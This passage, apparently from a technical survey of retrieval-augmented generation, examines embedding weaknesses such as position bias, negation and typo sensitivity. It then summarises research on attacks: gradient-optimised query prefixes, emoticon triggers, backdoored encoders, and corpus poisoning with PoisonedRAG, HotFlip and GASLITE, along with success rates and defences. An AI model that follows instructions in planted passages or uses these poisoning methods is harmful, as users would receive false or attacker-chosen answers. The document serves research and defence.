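Most of the models favoured the beginning of a document, though NV-Embed-v2 favoured the end. KaLM-Embedding-12B had the best score of the ten on MMTEB, a standard multilingual benchmark, but lost more than half its score on the longest documents. Zeng and colleagues link this to training on short texts. Position matters less at the chunk sizes RAG systems commonly use. Microsoft's suggested size of 512 tokens falls in the shortest group, and OpenAI's default of 800 in the next one, where sensitivity averaged 0.32.

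The preference comes largely from training data. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) trained eight language models as encoders, each separately on four sets of about 41,000 examples. In three of the sets, the answer always lay in the same third of the document, and in the fourth, answers were spread evenly. All eight models came to favour whichever third held the answers. Spreading the answers evenly reduced position sensitivity by 56 to 87 per cent without a general loss of quality. Qwen3-0.6B averaged 0.66 on one benchmark after training on the evenly spread set, and 0.55 after training on answers at the beginning.

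In ordinary training sets, answers are spread very unevenly through the text. According to *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025), Coelho and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning on MS MARCO strengthens the preference for beginnings, because its answers tend to come early. Yu and colleagues found the same imbalance in data they made themselves. They asked a language model for questions about each third of a Wikipedia article, but 70 per cent of the questions that passed their checks were about the first third.

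Encoders learn other shortcuts too. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) cites work in which encoders favoured formal prose and text written by language models, possibly because its wording is more predictable.

### Negation, exclusion, numbers and names

A question can share nearly all its words with a passage that supports the opposite answer. The NevIR benchmark tests this with pairs of passages that differ only in a negation, such as whether a box is locked or unlocked. Each passage has its own question, and a system gets credit only if it ranks the right passage higher for both questions. Random guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time, but a system that ignores the negation scores zero because it ranks the same passage first both times.

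Most of the models in the original NevIR study scored at or below chance. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) found that newer encoders such as GritLM did better. Language models that read a list of passages and reorder it did best, but still worse than people.

Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Is Not Position*, put the NevIR passages into a working hybrid search. A Qwen3 encoder supplied 70 per cent of the ranking score, and two keyword-based methods supplied the rest. The search ranked the right passage above its counterpart for 52 per cent of questions, but got both questions right in only 11 per cent of pairs. These figures imply that it got exactly one question right in about 83 per cent of pairs, as happens when the negation hardly affects the ranking. The results are not comparable with published NevIR scores, because Bian and colleagues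 ranked the pairs within a larger set of search results and left out pairs that the search had missed.

The two passages also had similar average ranks, 4.0 and 4.2, and both were in the top ten for 93 per cent of questions. A RAG system that passes on ten chunks would therefore usually give the generator both the right passage and one that supports the opposite answer. A system that passes on only the top chunk would give it the right passage for just 34 per cent of questions.

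Reranking helped a great deal. When the language model Qwen3-14B graded the top 20 passages, both questions came out right in 59 per cent of pairs. A smaller dedicated reranker, BGE, reached 43 per cent. A perfect score may not be achievable, because the benchmark's labels are uncertain. When Bian and colleagues had 76 of the questions reviewed by hand, the review found no difference between the passages for 19 and could not settle another four.

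Questions that exclude something pose a related problem. Someone might ask which drugs do not interact with a particular blood thinner. A leaflet listing the drugs that do interact with it is on the right topic and probably repeats the blood thinner's name, while a page about a safe drug may not mention it at all. The ExcluIR benchmark contains such questions, for example which flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands. van den Elsen and colleagues found that training on NevIR did not reliably improve results on ExcluIR, or vice versa. The exception was a cross-encoder, a standard type of reranker. This suggests that most models had learned the patterns of one dataset rather than how negation works.

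There is less evidence on numbers and names. Fayyaz and colleagues attributed 2 of their 60 failures to numbers, too few to show how often encoders confuse one year or dose with another. In one of their examples, a question about "esteban gomez" failed to match a passage about the same person, spelled "estevao gomes". The literal-match tests each use different names for the same subject, so they don't show how often an encoder confuses two people with nearly identical names.

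### Noisy documents and badly placed cuts

Text extracted from web pages often mixes subjects, because the extraction software also picks up user comments and standard site text. Dinzinger, Caspari and colleagues imitated this in *Investigating the Robustness of Embedding Models on Noisy Input Texts* by padding short passages from MS MARCO with text from other web pages. They then searched for the padded passages in collections of 200,000 documents.

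The subject of the added text affected scores far more than its length did. GTE-Qwen2-7B, the strongest of the six encoders tested, scored 83 on the original passages. When related text was added to bring the documents to 500 tokens, it scored between 77 and 82, depending on where the original passage appeared, compared with between 13 and 37 when the added text was unrelated. At 4,000 tokens, with related text making up 98 per cent of the document, it still scored above 73.

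A simplified calculation shows why, in which a document's embedding is the average of the passage's vector and the added text's vector, weighted by length. In a 500-token document, the passage has a weight of about 0.14 and the added text 0.86. The passage is assumed to have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the question.

- If the added text is unrelated to both (cosine 0), the document's cosine with the question is 0.14 × 0.8 / √(0.14² + 0.86²) = 0.13.
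- If the added text is on the same subject, with a cosine of 0.6 to both, the document's cosine comes to 0.66.

A distractor with a cosine similarity of 0.6 would outrank the first document but not the second. Encoders do not simply average separate pieces of text, so the size of the real effect differs.

Cutting documents into chunks removes much of the unrelated text but also loses some context. Dinzinger and colleagues measured both effects with the Jina v3 encoder. On TREC-COVID, a collection of documents averaging about 320 tokens, fixed-length chunks lowered the score from 77.7 to 73.0. Late chunking encodes the whole document before dividing it, so each chunk's vector still reflects the surrounding text. It scored 77.5, which suggests that the fixed-length chunks did worse mainly because they lacked this context. On three other collections of short documents, fixed-length chunks lowered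 the score by about one point or less.

Long documents scored higher when they were split into chunks. On documents padded with unrelated text, averaging about 2,100 tokens, fixed-length chunks raised the score from 23 to 44. Late chunking reached 42, and semantic chunking, which cuts where the subject seems to change, reached only 34. Cuts at the known boundaries of the inserted passages scored 79, so much of the remaining loss came from where the other methods cut. The gap between these perfect cuts and the other methods would probably be smaller on real pages, where the subject seldom changes so abruptly. The largest gain, from 34 to 74 on the book-length texts of NarrativeQA, is weaker evidence for chunking. Those texts average 75,000 tokens and the encoder accepts about 8,000, so without chunking it could not have read most of each text.

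Splitting a document in the wrong place can also make a chunk misleading. Suppose a handbook lets contractors carry over five days of leave, but the heading "Contractors" ends up in the previous chunk. The remaining text looks like a rule for all staff, and it may closely match an employee's question.

### From the wrong passage to the wrong answer

A retrieval error can harm the answer because the generator doesn't receive the right passage or because a wrong one misleads it. Fayyaz and colleagues separated these effects by giving two OpenAI models a single passage or none. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

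| Passage given to the model | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the answer | 88.0 | 93.6 |
| None | 52.0 | 64.8 |
| Names the subject but lacks the answer | 44.0 | 62.8 |
| Names the subject and gives a false answer | 32.0 | 30.8 |

GPT-4o scored 64.8 with no documents and 30.8 with misleading passages. The paper's abstract reports this drop as 34 per cent, but it is 34 percentage points, or about half of the correct answers. For GPT-4o-mini the drop was 20 points. GPT-4o had made the passages misleading by replacing each correct answer with a plausible wrong one, such as Electronic Arts for Ubisoft. The prompt also told the models to answer from the document, so a model that repeated the false answer was following its instructions. The 34-point drop is therefore not an estimate of how much ordinary retrieval errors reduce performance.

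Ordinary retrieval errors more often resemble the third row, where the passage is about the right subject but lacks the answer. Compared with no passage, this lowered GPT-4o's score by 2 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 8, partly because a model sometimes replied that the document didn't contain the information. Compared with the right passage, the scores fell by 31 and 44 points. In this test, most of the harm came from losing the evidence, not from distraction. Both models date from 2024. GPT-4o, the larger one, was less easily distracted by a passage without an answer but no better at resisting a false one.

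Random text can even help. According to Dinzinger and colleagues' summary of *The Power of Noise* (2024), Cuconasu and colleagues found that adding irrelevant chunks sometimes raised accuracy by more than 30 per cent, an effect researchers do not yet fully understand. They also found that accuracy was highest when the right document was next to the question in the prompt and lowest when it was in the middle. An extra chunk might therefore do harm just by moving the right one to a worse place.

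A plausible distractor is more dangerous than random text because it can contain something that looks like the answer. Unlike a text about a Nigerian town, the chunk about contractors contains a number of leave days that the generator can copy, and nothing in the chunk indicates that the number applies to somebody else. The search also selects text that resembles the question, so such chunks are more likely to reach the prompt. Retrieving fewer wildly irrelevant results may therefore leave the most misleading ones in place.

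If the retriever also returns the right chunk, the generator may be able to tell the two apart. When Qwen3-14B graded the NevIR passages in the reranking test, it gave both passages of a pair the same grade for 27 per cent of the questions, usually the highest grade. Leading models are much larger and may do better. A generator also receives both passages together and can compare them, whereas Qwen3-14B graded each one separately.

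The accuracy figures also depend on what the model already knows. GPT-4o could answer 65 per cent of the questions without any passage because they concerned facts from Wikipedia. It wouldn't know a company's leave policy, so its accuracy without the handbook would be close to zero and a distractor could hardly lower it. The distractor could still lead the assistant to state the contractors' limit confidently instead of saying that it didn't know. An accuracy score counts both replies as failures, even though an employee might make plans based on the wrong limit.

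## How small changes to a question change what is retrieved

Two employees who want to know the same rule will seldom type the same question, and the encoder gives each version its own vector. In *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025) measured how much the wording matters, using questions from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark with 15 million passages. GPT-4o rewrote each question in a more formal tone, padded it with unnecessary detail or made it vaguer. A program added typing errors to 10 or 25 per cent of the words by replacing letters with their neighbours on the keyboard. The table gives the percentage of relevant passages that the BGE encoder and BM25, the keyword method, ranked in the top five.

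| Search method and dataset | Original | Formal tone | Added detail | Ambiguity | Typos, 10% | Typos, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE, HotpotQA | 72 | 69 | 67 | 64 | 63 | 48 |
| BGE, Natural Questions | 65 | 62 | 55 | 52 | 50 | 34 |
| BGE, BioASQ | 36 | 35 | 33 | 30 | 30 | 28 |
| BM25, HotpotQA | 61 | 54 | 45 | 49 | 54 | 42 |
| BM25, Natural Questions | 36 | 33 | 24 | 24 | 26 | 17 |
| BM25, BioASQ | 45 | 38 | 25 | 33 | 36 | 30 |

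Formal wording affected BGE least. Its recall on Natural Questions fell from 65 to 50 when only 10 per cent of words were misspelled, which is one word in an eight-word question. An encoder may split a misspelled name into tokens that have little to do with the name. Real users' typing errors may do slightly less damage, because the program that added the errors left common words such as "the" alone and misspelled the words that carry the meaning.

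Vague questions reduced performance nearly as much, but the encoder caused only part of the drop. The researchers had GPT-4o make the questions unclear, for example by replacing "rapper" with "artist", and no retriever can recover information that the question no longer contains.

Neither keyword search nor embedding search has a clear advantage in handling typos. On Natural Questions, the heavier typos reduced the score of BM25, a keyword method, by 52 per cent and that of BGE, an embedding model, by 47 per cent. Perçin and colleagues conclude that keyword search copes better, and BM25 did lose fewer percentage points on both HotpotQA and Natural Questions, but it also started lower. Adding detail to the question produced a clearer difference. On BioASQ, BM25 lost 45 per cent of its recall and BGE only 8 per cent, probably because BM25 counts matching words and the added detail gives it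 many irrelevant ones to match.

### Which part of the system loses most

A badly typed question can harm the answer through both the retriever and the generator, since both receive it. To separate these effects, the researchers also gave each generator only the right passages. They then calculated how closely changes in the whole system's answers followed changes in each part. The table shows the correlations for BGE with Llama-3.1-8B, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

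| Change to the question | Natural Questions: retriever | Natural Questions: generator | BioASQ: retriever | BioASQ: generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added detail | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Formal tone | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Ambiguity | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Typos, 10% | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Typos, 25% | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

On both datasets, typos did harm mainly by making retrieval worse. Generators given the right passages could mostly handle misspelled questions, especially at the 10 per cent level. When questions were made wordier or more ambiguous, the main source of harm depended on the subject. It was the retriever on Natural Questions and the generator on BioASQ, where generators handled these medical questions poorly even when given the right passages.

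These correlations are all weak. The highest, 0.40, accounts for only 16 per cent of the variation, so they indicate which part matters more but not how much of the loss it causes. The generators had 7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may handle wordy questions better. The test systems also had no reranker.

### Questions that the system rewrites

A rewriting step, like the one in OpenAI's file-search tool, can also change the question. An employee might ask about contractors' leave and then type "And how many days can I carry over?" The second question is unclear on its own, so many systems have a language model rewrite it before the search. If the model rewrites it as a question about contractors, the retriever will find the contractors' rule, which matches the rewritten question but doesn't apply to this employee.

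Some systems go further and have a model write a hypothetical answer, then search for passages close to it, since an answer often resembles another answer more than it resembles a question. But the model doesn't know the company's policy. If it guesses five days, the search vector will reflect a number that the employee never mentioned and that may match the contractors' chunk.

Perçin and colleagues did not test such rewriting steps, and they note that rewriting often improves retrieval. Their paraphrases are still indirect evidence, because a language model wrote them. GPT-4o's formal versions, which were supposed to keep the meaning, lowered recall by 1 to 3 points for the two encoders. The versions with added detail, which are closer to hypothetical answers, lowered it by 2 to 9 points. Unlike a real rewriting step, these paraphrases were not meant to improve retrieval. They show that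 a rewrite that looks faithful can change the results, but not how often real systems drift from what users meant.

The problem can build up when a language model acts as a search agent, which reads the results, writes a new query and searches again. A wrong passage in the first round can influence the second query. *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) studies a system in which every search combines the agent's latest query with the user's original question. This should limit how far later searches drift from that question, but anything harmful in it also affects every round.

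### A prefix that steers the search

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Perturbation in Retrieval-Augmented Generation based Large Language Models*, changed questions deliberately. They looked for a few tokens that, when placed in front of a question, would make the search return a passage of their choice. That passage is an ordinary one already in the collection, so the attacker plants nothing. For an encoder built for retrieval, their method, gradient-guided prompt perturbation, minimises

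L = 1 − cos(e′, M(a‖u)) + λ cos(e, M(a‖u))

Here M is the encoder, u the question, a the prefix and a‖u the two joined together. The embedding of the chosen passage is e′, and that of the right passage is e. The loss L falls as the question's embedding moves towards e′ and away from e, and λ, normally 1, sets the weight given to moving away from e. In the two-vector example from the first section, the question's shift lowers L from 1.16 to 0.84.

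Testing every possible prefix is impractical because five tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 allow more than 10²² combinations. The researchers therefore started with the tokens that contribute most to the chosen passage's embedding, then used the encoder's gradients, which indicate how the loss responds to each token, to find better ones. The search succeeded when the chosen passage entered the top-k and the correct one dropped out.

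They tested the method on four collections of 1,000 entries each, about film professionals, basketball players, books and Nobel laureates. The chosen passage ranked first for 11 to 72 per cent of questions, depending on the collection and the model. Three of the four models were general language models used as encoders, and some retrieved poorly even before any attack. GPT-J-6B missed the right passage in its top ten for nearly half of the film questions, and the researchers excluded those questions. SFR-Embedding-Mistral is the better guide because it was the only model built for retrieval. With ten-token prefixes, its rates across the four collections were 19, 23, 29 and 72 per cent.

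Even these rates may be higher than an attacker could expect elsewhere, since entries in such a collection resemble each other and the prefix has to move the question's embedding only a short distance. The attacker also needs the encoder's gradients and must know the question in advance, because the method fits each prefix to one question and one chosen passage.

Hu and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the encoder's last layer to detect the prefixes. It rated a question with an attack prefix as more suspicious than one with a harmless prefix 86 to 100 per cent of the time, but it had been trained on prefixes from the same attack.

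### An emoticon that outweighs the topic

*EmoRAG* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the attacker plants passages containing an unusual emoticon, a face made of punctuation marks. The system retrieves these passages when a question contains the same emoticon, even if they are about something else entirely. The attack doesn't need gradients or a particular question.

The researchers planted five passages in each of three collections: Natural Questions, MS MARCO and 3.3 million code files from GitHub. The systems also retrieved five passages per question, so the paper's F1 score here equals the share of retrieved passages that were planted. That share was 96 to 100 per cent for all seven retrievers when the question contained the emoticon, and zero when it did not.

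According to the paper's abstract, a single emoticon achieves nearly 100 per cent success, but the main results come from eight copies in the question and eight in each planted passage, half at the start and half at the end. With Contriever, one copy at the start was enough for planted passages to take more than 92 per cent of the retrieved places. Copies at the end alone had little effect, which is reassuring because people usually put emoticons after a sentence. About 83 per cent of the 96 emoticons tested worked almost perfectly, and those with more complex structures usually worked better. In a test of seven emoticons, a question containing a different emoticon from the planted passages did not retrieve them. A user would therefore have to type exactly the attacker's emoticon, and the most effective ones are probably not the most common.

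Zhou and colleagues attribute the effect to how rarely these tokens appear in training. Encoders never learned to treat them as unimportant, so a rare token can dominate the vector. In their two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, ordinary questions were spread out, but questions with the emoticon formed a tight cluster. Emojis worked much less well, which fits this explanation because they are often already in a model's vocabulary.

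Their explanation for why the start matters is less complete. They argue that an emoticon there shifts the position number of every later word, and that the encoder adds this number to the word's vector. Older encoders such as Contriever work this way, but models based on Mistral and Qwen2 instead represent the distance between words, which doesn't change when text is inserted at the start.

The claim that larger models are more vulnerable is also weak. The four models with about 7 billion parameters scored 100 per cent, while the three with 110 to 124 million scored 96 to 99 per cent. These scores are so close to the maximum that the test can hardly distinguish between the models, and differences in design and training data could also explain the gap. Hu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about prefixes. The smallest of their three general language models was the easiest to steer,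 which they attributed partly to its size. But it had 6 billion parameters and the others about 7 billion, which is too small a difference to show that size mattered.

When planted passages filled all of the top five results, GPT-4o and two smaller generators gave the attacker's answer for 94 to 100 per cent of questions. They were prompted to answer strictly from the retrieved text, so these rates mostly reflect the success of the retrieval step. Robust-RAG and Self-RAG, two systems designed to cope with unreliable passages, still gave the attacker's answer for 76 to 91 per cent of questions.

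The researchers tried several defences:

- **Retrieving more passages** helped little, because the emoticon also moves the question away from the relevant ones.
- **Perplexity**, a measure of how unusual a text is, caught planted passages only at the cost of many false alarms.
- **A trained classifier** recognised text containing emoticons with 99.2 per cent accuracy. That sounds better than it is. If it makes errors at the same rate on clean text, it would wrongly flag about 21,000 of the 2.7 million passages in Natural Questions to find five planted ones.
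- **Paraphrasing the question** cut the success rate from 100 per cent to zero, because the paraphrases dropped the emoticon.

The paraphrasing defence used five versions of each question, with a separate search and answer for each, and the researchers consider this too much computation. One rewrite might be enough, since it only has to remove the emoticon. Systems that already rewrite questions may therefore have some protection. Removing strings of punctuation before the search would take even less computation, but it could make searches for code less accurate.

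### Encoders with a backdoor

The attacks described so far exploit weaknesses in an encoder that was trained normally. An attacker who can influence training can instead add examples that pair questions containing a trigger with the attacker's passage, and the encoder learns to match them along with the legitimate pairs.

Clop and Teglia (2024), in *Backdoored Retrievers for Prompt Injection Attacks on Retrieval Augmented Generation*, used a topic as the trigger. They added pairs to the encoder's training set, linking questions about Alzheimer's disease, or nutrition in a second test, to one planted document. The document then ranked first for 97 to 100 per cent of the questions on the topic. For comparison, they also added passages on the topic to the collection without changing the encoder. One of these passages ranked first for 17 to 63 per cent of the Alzheimer's questions and only 6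 to 14 per cent of the nutrition questions, which cover a broader subject and share no single keyword.

The backdoor did not make ordinary searches worse. On NFCorpus, a small medical collection, the top result was relevant for 48 per cent of questions before training. This rose to 52 per cent after training on clean data and to 51 or 52 per cent after training on poisoned data. A developer who checked only this score would see an improvement and no sign of the backdoor.

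The planted document contained instructions, for example to advertise a meal service. With Llama-3 and Mistral as generators, the whole attack succeeded for at least 91 per cent of questions on the topic. With Vicuna, the rate ranged from 17 to 92 per cent, so the attack can still often fail at the generator after the document is retrieved. The attack works only if the victim both trains on the attacker's data and indexes the attacker's document.

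Other work used different triggers. *TrojanRAG* (2024) also reports a backdoor that leaves normal queries working. According to Clop and Teglia, Long and colleagues built an encoder that favours the attacker's passages when a question contains a grammatical error. Users can set off such a backdoor by accident.

In *Backdoor in the Loop*, the victim downloads a tampered encoder and uses it on clean documents, so the attacker needs no access to the document collection. Xu and colleagues made such encoders by training E5 and Contriever on data in which about 9 per cent of the examples were poisoned. They tested the encoders with a search agent on 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and TriviaQA. In one attack, the trigger made the encoder prefer passages of little relevance. The answers' F1, the word-overlap score, changed by less than 2 points on ordinary questions, but the trigger lowered it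 by 19 to 31 points.

One of the triggers was a common English word, so questions can contain it without anyone inserting it. On sets of 90 unmodified questions that contained the word, F1 was 14 to 35 points lower than with the original encoders.

A second attack tied the trigger to an existing encyclopedia article about an Italian cathedral. For at least 99.8 per cent of triggered questions, the article appeared in the top three results in every round of search, even though the agent kept changing its queries. The agent searched for about one extra round on average, but its F1 score was still 22 to 30 points lower than with the same encoder on ordinary questions. A third attack, designed to waste resources, made searches 78 to 88 per cent longer at its strongest setting.

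Retraining the encoder on 27,500 clean examples did not remove the backdoor, even when 30 per cent of its parameters were deleted first. Triggered questions still scored 23 to 30 points below ordinary ones. Attackers can also make a backdoor harder for existing detectors to find. However, the backdoored encoders also retrieved the cathedral article for about 2 per cent of ordinary questions, while the original encoders never did. A simpler check might therefore be to log which documents are retrieved most often and look for any that come up for unrelated questions. This would work less well against the first attack, which has no single target document.

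### Who can change somebody else's question

Clop and Teglia point out that users have little reason to sabotage their own searches, since a user who wants a false answer can write one. This makes any attack that requires unusual text in the question less of a threat. The main exception is a system that judges what people submit. For example, an assistant might decide whether submitted code is safe by comparing it with known examples. The submitted code then serves as the question, and its writer may well want the assistant to retrieve the wrong examples. Zhou and colleagues describe this case and a similar one for the scoring of reviews.

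Otherwise, the attacker has to get text into another person's question. Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues argue in *AIP* that this is often infeasible because the user's input is fixed or protected. They consider shared instructional prompts a more realistic route, since people reuse them widely and rarely check them. This seems the most plausible route through the question, but the prompt's words affect retrieval only if the system encodes them together with the question, and a rewriting step may remove them. The attacker also doesn't know what the user will ask, so a prefix fitted to one known question would not be enough.

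Applications often add words to a question by design, such as the name of a department or product. This is probably far more common than any attack, and most of it is harmless or useful. When the extra words do harm, the cause is likely the same as with added detail in the tests by Perçin and colleagues. Developers can check for harm by running their searches with and without the extra words.

A malicious browser extension could add text to a question just before the user sends it. This route seems the least likely, because an extension that can edit the page can usually also read the conversation and change the answer on the screen, which is more direct than manipulating the retriever. An attacker might still use it to make a false answer come with genuine-looking sources.

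Attackers don't need to change the question if they choose a trigger that users will type anyway. *Phantom* (2024) plants a passage that is retrieved only when a question contains a certain name, such as an athlete's. With a backdoored encoder, the trigger can be a topic or a common word. The attacker then needs access to the collection, the training data or the encoder. Of these, the encoder may be the easiest to overlook, because training one is expensive and, as Xu and colleagues point out, developers commonly download one from a public repository. No one knows how many of those encoders contain a backdoor. Developers can reduce the risk by downloading from the original publisher and verifying the file, but this doesn't help if the publisher's training data was poisoned.

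## Experiments with passages written to be retrieved

Many attackers can add a document to a collection, but few can tamper with an encoder or insert text into another person's question. An attacker who adds a document has to write a passage that the search will return and the generator will base its answer on.

### Two conditions for a crafted passage

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the now common split between two requirements for an attacker's passage. The retrieval condition requires the passage to enter the top-k for a question the attacker has chosen. The generation condition requires the generator to give the attacker's answer after reading the passage. Zou and colleagues check the generation condition with the passage as the only context, assuming that a passage that works alone is more likely to work among others.

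The two conditions can conflict. No text is closer to a question than the question itself, but a copy of the question doesn't contain an answer. PoisonedRAG therefore joins two pieces of text. The first is meant to get the passage retrieved. An attacker who can't inspect the encoder copies the question, while an attacker with access to the encoder starts from the question and optimises its wording. The second piece is a false claim of about 30 words, written by GPT-4. GPT-4 then tries to answer the question from the claim, and writes a new claim if it doesn't give the false answer. On average this took between one and three attempts. In the handbook example, the passage might repeat the employee's question about leave days and add that the company raised the limit to 30 days in March.

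The researchers took 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three datasets and planted five passages for each question, the same number the system retrieved. When the planted passages included copied questions, the language model PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer for 97 per cent of questions on Natural Questions, 99 per cent on HotpotQA and 91 per cent on MS MARCO. Without the attack, it answered 70 to 83 per cent correctly.

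Zou and colleagues also planted the pieces separately. In the table, "places" is the percentage of retrieved places that the planted texts took, and "answers" is the percentage of questions that received the attacker's answer.

| Planted text | Natural Questions: places | Natural Questions: answers | HotpotQA: places | HotpotQA: answers | MS MARCO: places | MS MARCO: answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
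| Question only | 100 | 3 | 100 | 6 | 100 | 2 |
| Gibberish optimised for retrieval | 99 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 97 | 3 |
| False claim only | 48 | 69 | 99 | 100 | 36 | 57 |
| Question and false claim | 96 | 97 | 100 | 99 | 89 | 91 |

Texts that met only the retrieval condition filled the results but almost never produced the attacker's answer. The false claim was more effective on its own. On HotpotQA, it worked as well without the copied question as with it, because a short text on exactly the right subject already ranks high.

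In the last row, the planted passages took nearly every place, so the generator received little other text, which helps explain the 97 per cent. The third row is more informative about the generator because, on Natural Questions, false claims took 48 per cent of the places but changed 69 per cent of the answers. For at least a fifth of the questions, PaLM 2 must therefore have followed a false claim even though real passages were also retrieved.

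These datasets cover general knowledge. In *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation Within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, Xian, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested retrieval in medical question answering, using 225 combinations of collection, retriever, question and planted information. The retrievers reliably returned the planted documents for the questions the attacker had chosen. According to Xian and colleagues, this happens because a planted document's embedding differs from the question's mostly in ways that leave the similarity between them high.

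### Searching for text close to many questions

A copied question ties a passage to one question. A few months before PoisonedRAG, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, had tried something broader, namely passages that come up for questions the attacker has never seen. They took a sample of n questions and looked for the sequence of tokens a with the highest average score:

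maximise (1/n) Σᵢ E(qᵢ) · E(a)

Here E(qᵢ) is the embedding of a sample question and E(a) is the embedding of the passage. Because the dot product is linear, the passage's average score across the questions equals its score with the average question vector. The attacker therefore has a single target, the centre of a group of questions, which is the kind of point where Li and colleagues planted vectors. The attacker doesn't need to read the collection, but must find text whose embedding points towards that centre.

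Zhong and colleagues used a method called HotFlip, which starts from an ordinary passage and picks one token at random. It uses the encoder's gradient to estimate how each possible replacement would change the score, then tries the most promising one, which avoids testing the whole vocabulary. After 5,000 rounds, the 50-token passage was gibberish to a human reader. To make several passages, the researchers sorted the sample questions into clusters and optimised one passage for each cluster.

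With the Contriever encoder, a single passage entered the top 20 for 84 per cent of new questions from Natural Questions. Fifty such passages were retrieved for 94 per cent of questions about finance, in a collection they were not written for. Other encoders were much harder to attack. Fifty passages were retrieved for 81 per cent of questions with a version of Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO, 34 per cent with ANCE and 19 per cent with DPR. It took 500 passages to reach at least half of the questions with every encoder. Passages written for one encoder almost never worked against another, with success below 0.5 per cent even between the two versions of Contriever, and keyword search never retrieved them.

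*GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) improved the search in three ways. Its method, GASLITE, averages the gradient over several slightly different versions of the text to better estimate the effect of a replacement. It changes up to 20 tokens in each round instead of one, and it checks that the finished text produces the intended tokens.

This check matters because an attacker can publish only text, and an encoder may split that text into different tokens from the ones the search found. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested Zhong and colleagues' passages, each written for one known question, by publishing them as text. With the E5 encoder, these passages reached the top ten for only 35 per cent of the questions, while GASLITE's passages reached the top ten for all of them.

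Both methods need the encoder's gradients. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, did without them for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, a commercial encoder. TROPT is a software framework that lets researchers combine search methods, models and objectives that earlier work kept in separate programs. They borrowed a search from attacks on language models that tries random token changes and keeps those that bring the passage's embedding closer to the centre of the questions' embeddings. This search needs only the embeddings that OpenAI's public interface returns.

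The researchers inserted ten passages, each carrying a malicious message, into the MS MARCO collection of more than 8 million. They wrote the passages using 61 questions about Harry Potter and tested them on 62 others. At least one planted passage reached the top ten for 72 to 76 per cent of the test questions, both with OpenAI's encoder and with E5, for which they used GASLITE. Because the test had only 62 questions, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower, and rates for other subjects may differ more. Still, the result weakens the argument that keeping an encoder's parameters secret protects it. An attacker would need to know which encoder the target system uses and be able to obtain its embeddings, which Tran and colleagues would call grey-box access.

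These search methods will probably keep improving, since progress on one kind of model seems to carry over to others. When Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked 14 methods by how well they attacked four encoders, the ranking closely matched the methods' ranking for attacks on language models, with a correlation of 0.94.

### One question, one subject or any question

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested GASLITE against nine encoders on the full MS MARCO collection, for three kinds of attacker, each with a different aim. Each passage was a readable message followed by 100 optimised tokens.

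| Attacker's aim | Passages planted | Questions with a planted passage in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| One known question | 1 per question | 100 per cent with all nine encoders, always in first place |
| Any question about one subject | 10 | More than 50 per cent with six of the nine encoders |
| Any question at all | 100 | 5 to 20 per cent with most encoders |

In the second and third tests, the questions were new to the attacker. The result of the second test is an average over eight subjects. For the third, the researchers wrote the passages using 25,000 questions and tested them on about 7,000 others. In that test, a single passage did not reach the top ten for any question.

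The earlier calculation for planted vectors explains most of this pattern. If questions about Harry Potter have a mean pairwise cosine of 0.5, their centre has a cosine of √0.5, or 0.71, with a typical question, which can be higher than the scores of many real passages. If questions on all subjects have a mean pairwise cosine of 0.1, the figure is only 0.32, and nearly any real passage on the right subject would score higher. Splitting the mixed questions into 100 clusters helps, but each cluster still contains a wide range of questions.

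The altered photograph in Zhang and colleagues' experiment did far better, but the captions it had to match varied much less than these questions.

The tests also help to answer a question that experiments with planted vectors left open, which is whether any text can act as a hub. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared GASLITE with a hypothetical attack that plants vectors at the exact centres of the questions. In the tests on single subjects, GASLITE's text achieved most of the planted vectors' success. Text can therefore get close enough to a centre for an attack to work, and an attacker targeting a narrow subject may gain little from being able to plant vectors directly.

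In one of two case studies, the researchers invented a phone brand and planted ten passages promoting it in MS MARCO, which also contained many passages about real phones. Ten copies of the plain advertisement never reached the top ten results. With optimised text added, the brand appeared in the top ten for 76 per cent of new questions about buying a phone, about as often as the iPhone.

In the other, they reused the ten Harry Potter passages written for MiniLM, the default encoder of the chat application OpenWebUI. They scattered the passages through the first of the seven novels and loaded all seven into the application, which cut them into chunks as usual. For 13 of 20 questions about Harry, a planted passage was among the three chunks passed to the generator, GPT-4o-mini. It portrayed him negatively in 7 answers. The sample is small, but it shows that retrieving a planted passage does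 not always change the answer.

### Why some encoders are easier targets

Contriever was by far the most vulnerable of the nine encoders. With one passage per subject, GASLITE reached the top ten for every question about that subject. Contriever ranks passages by dot product, which grows with the length of the vectors as well as with their alignment. An attacker can therefore look for text with an unusually long vector, which scores high for every question whose vector points in roughly the same direction. For known questions, GASLITE's passages scored 3.45 on average, compared with 1.41 for passages that just repeated the question.

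Cosine similarity removes this advantage. Results with Contriever are therefore a poor guide to other encoders, but Zhong and colleagues and many later studies obtained their most striking results with it. PoisonedRAG also used Contriever by default, but its results depend less on that choice. With cosine similarity, its attack still succeeded for 93 to 100 per cent of questions, presumably because a copied question is close to the original in any encoder.

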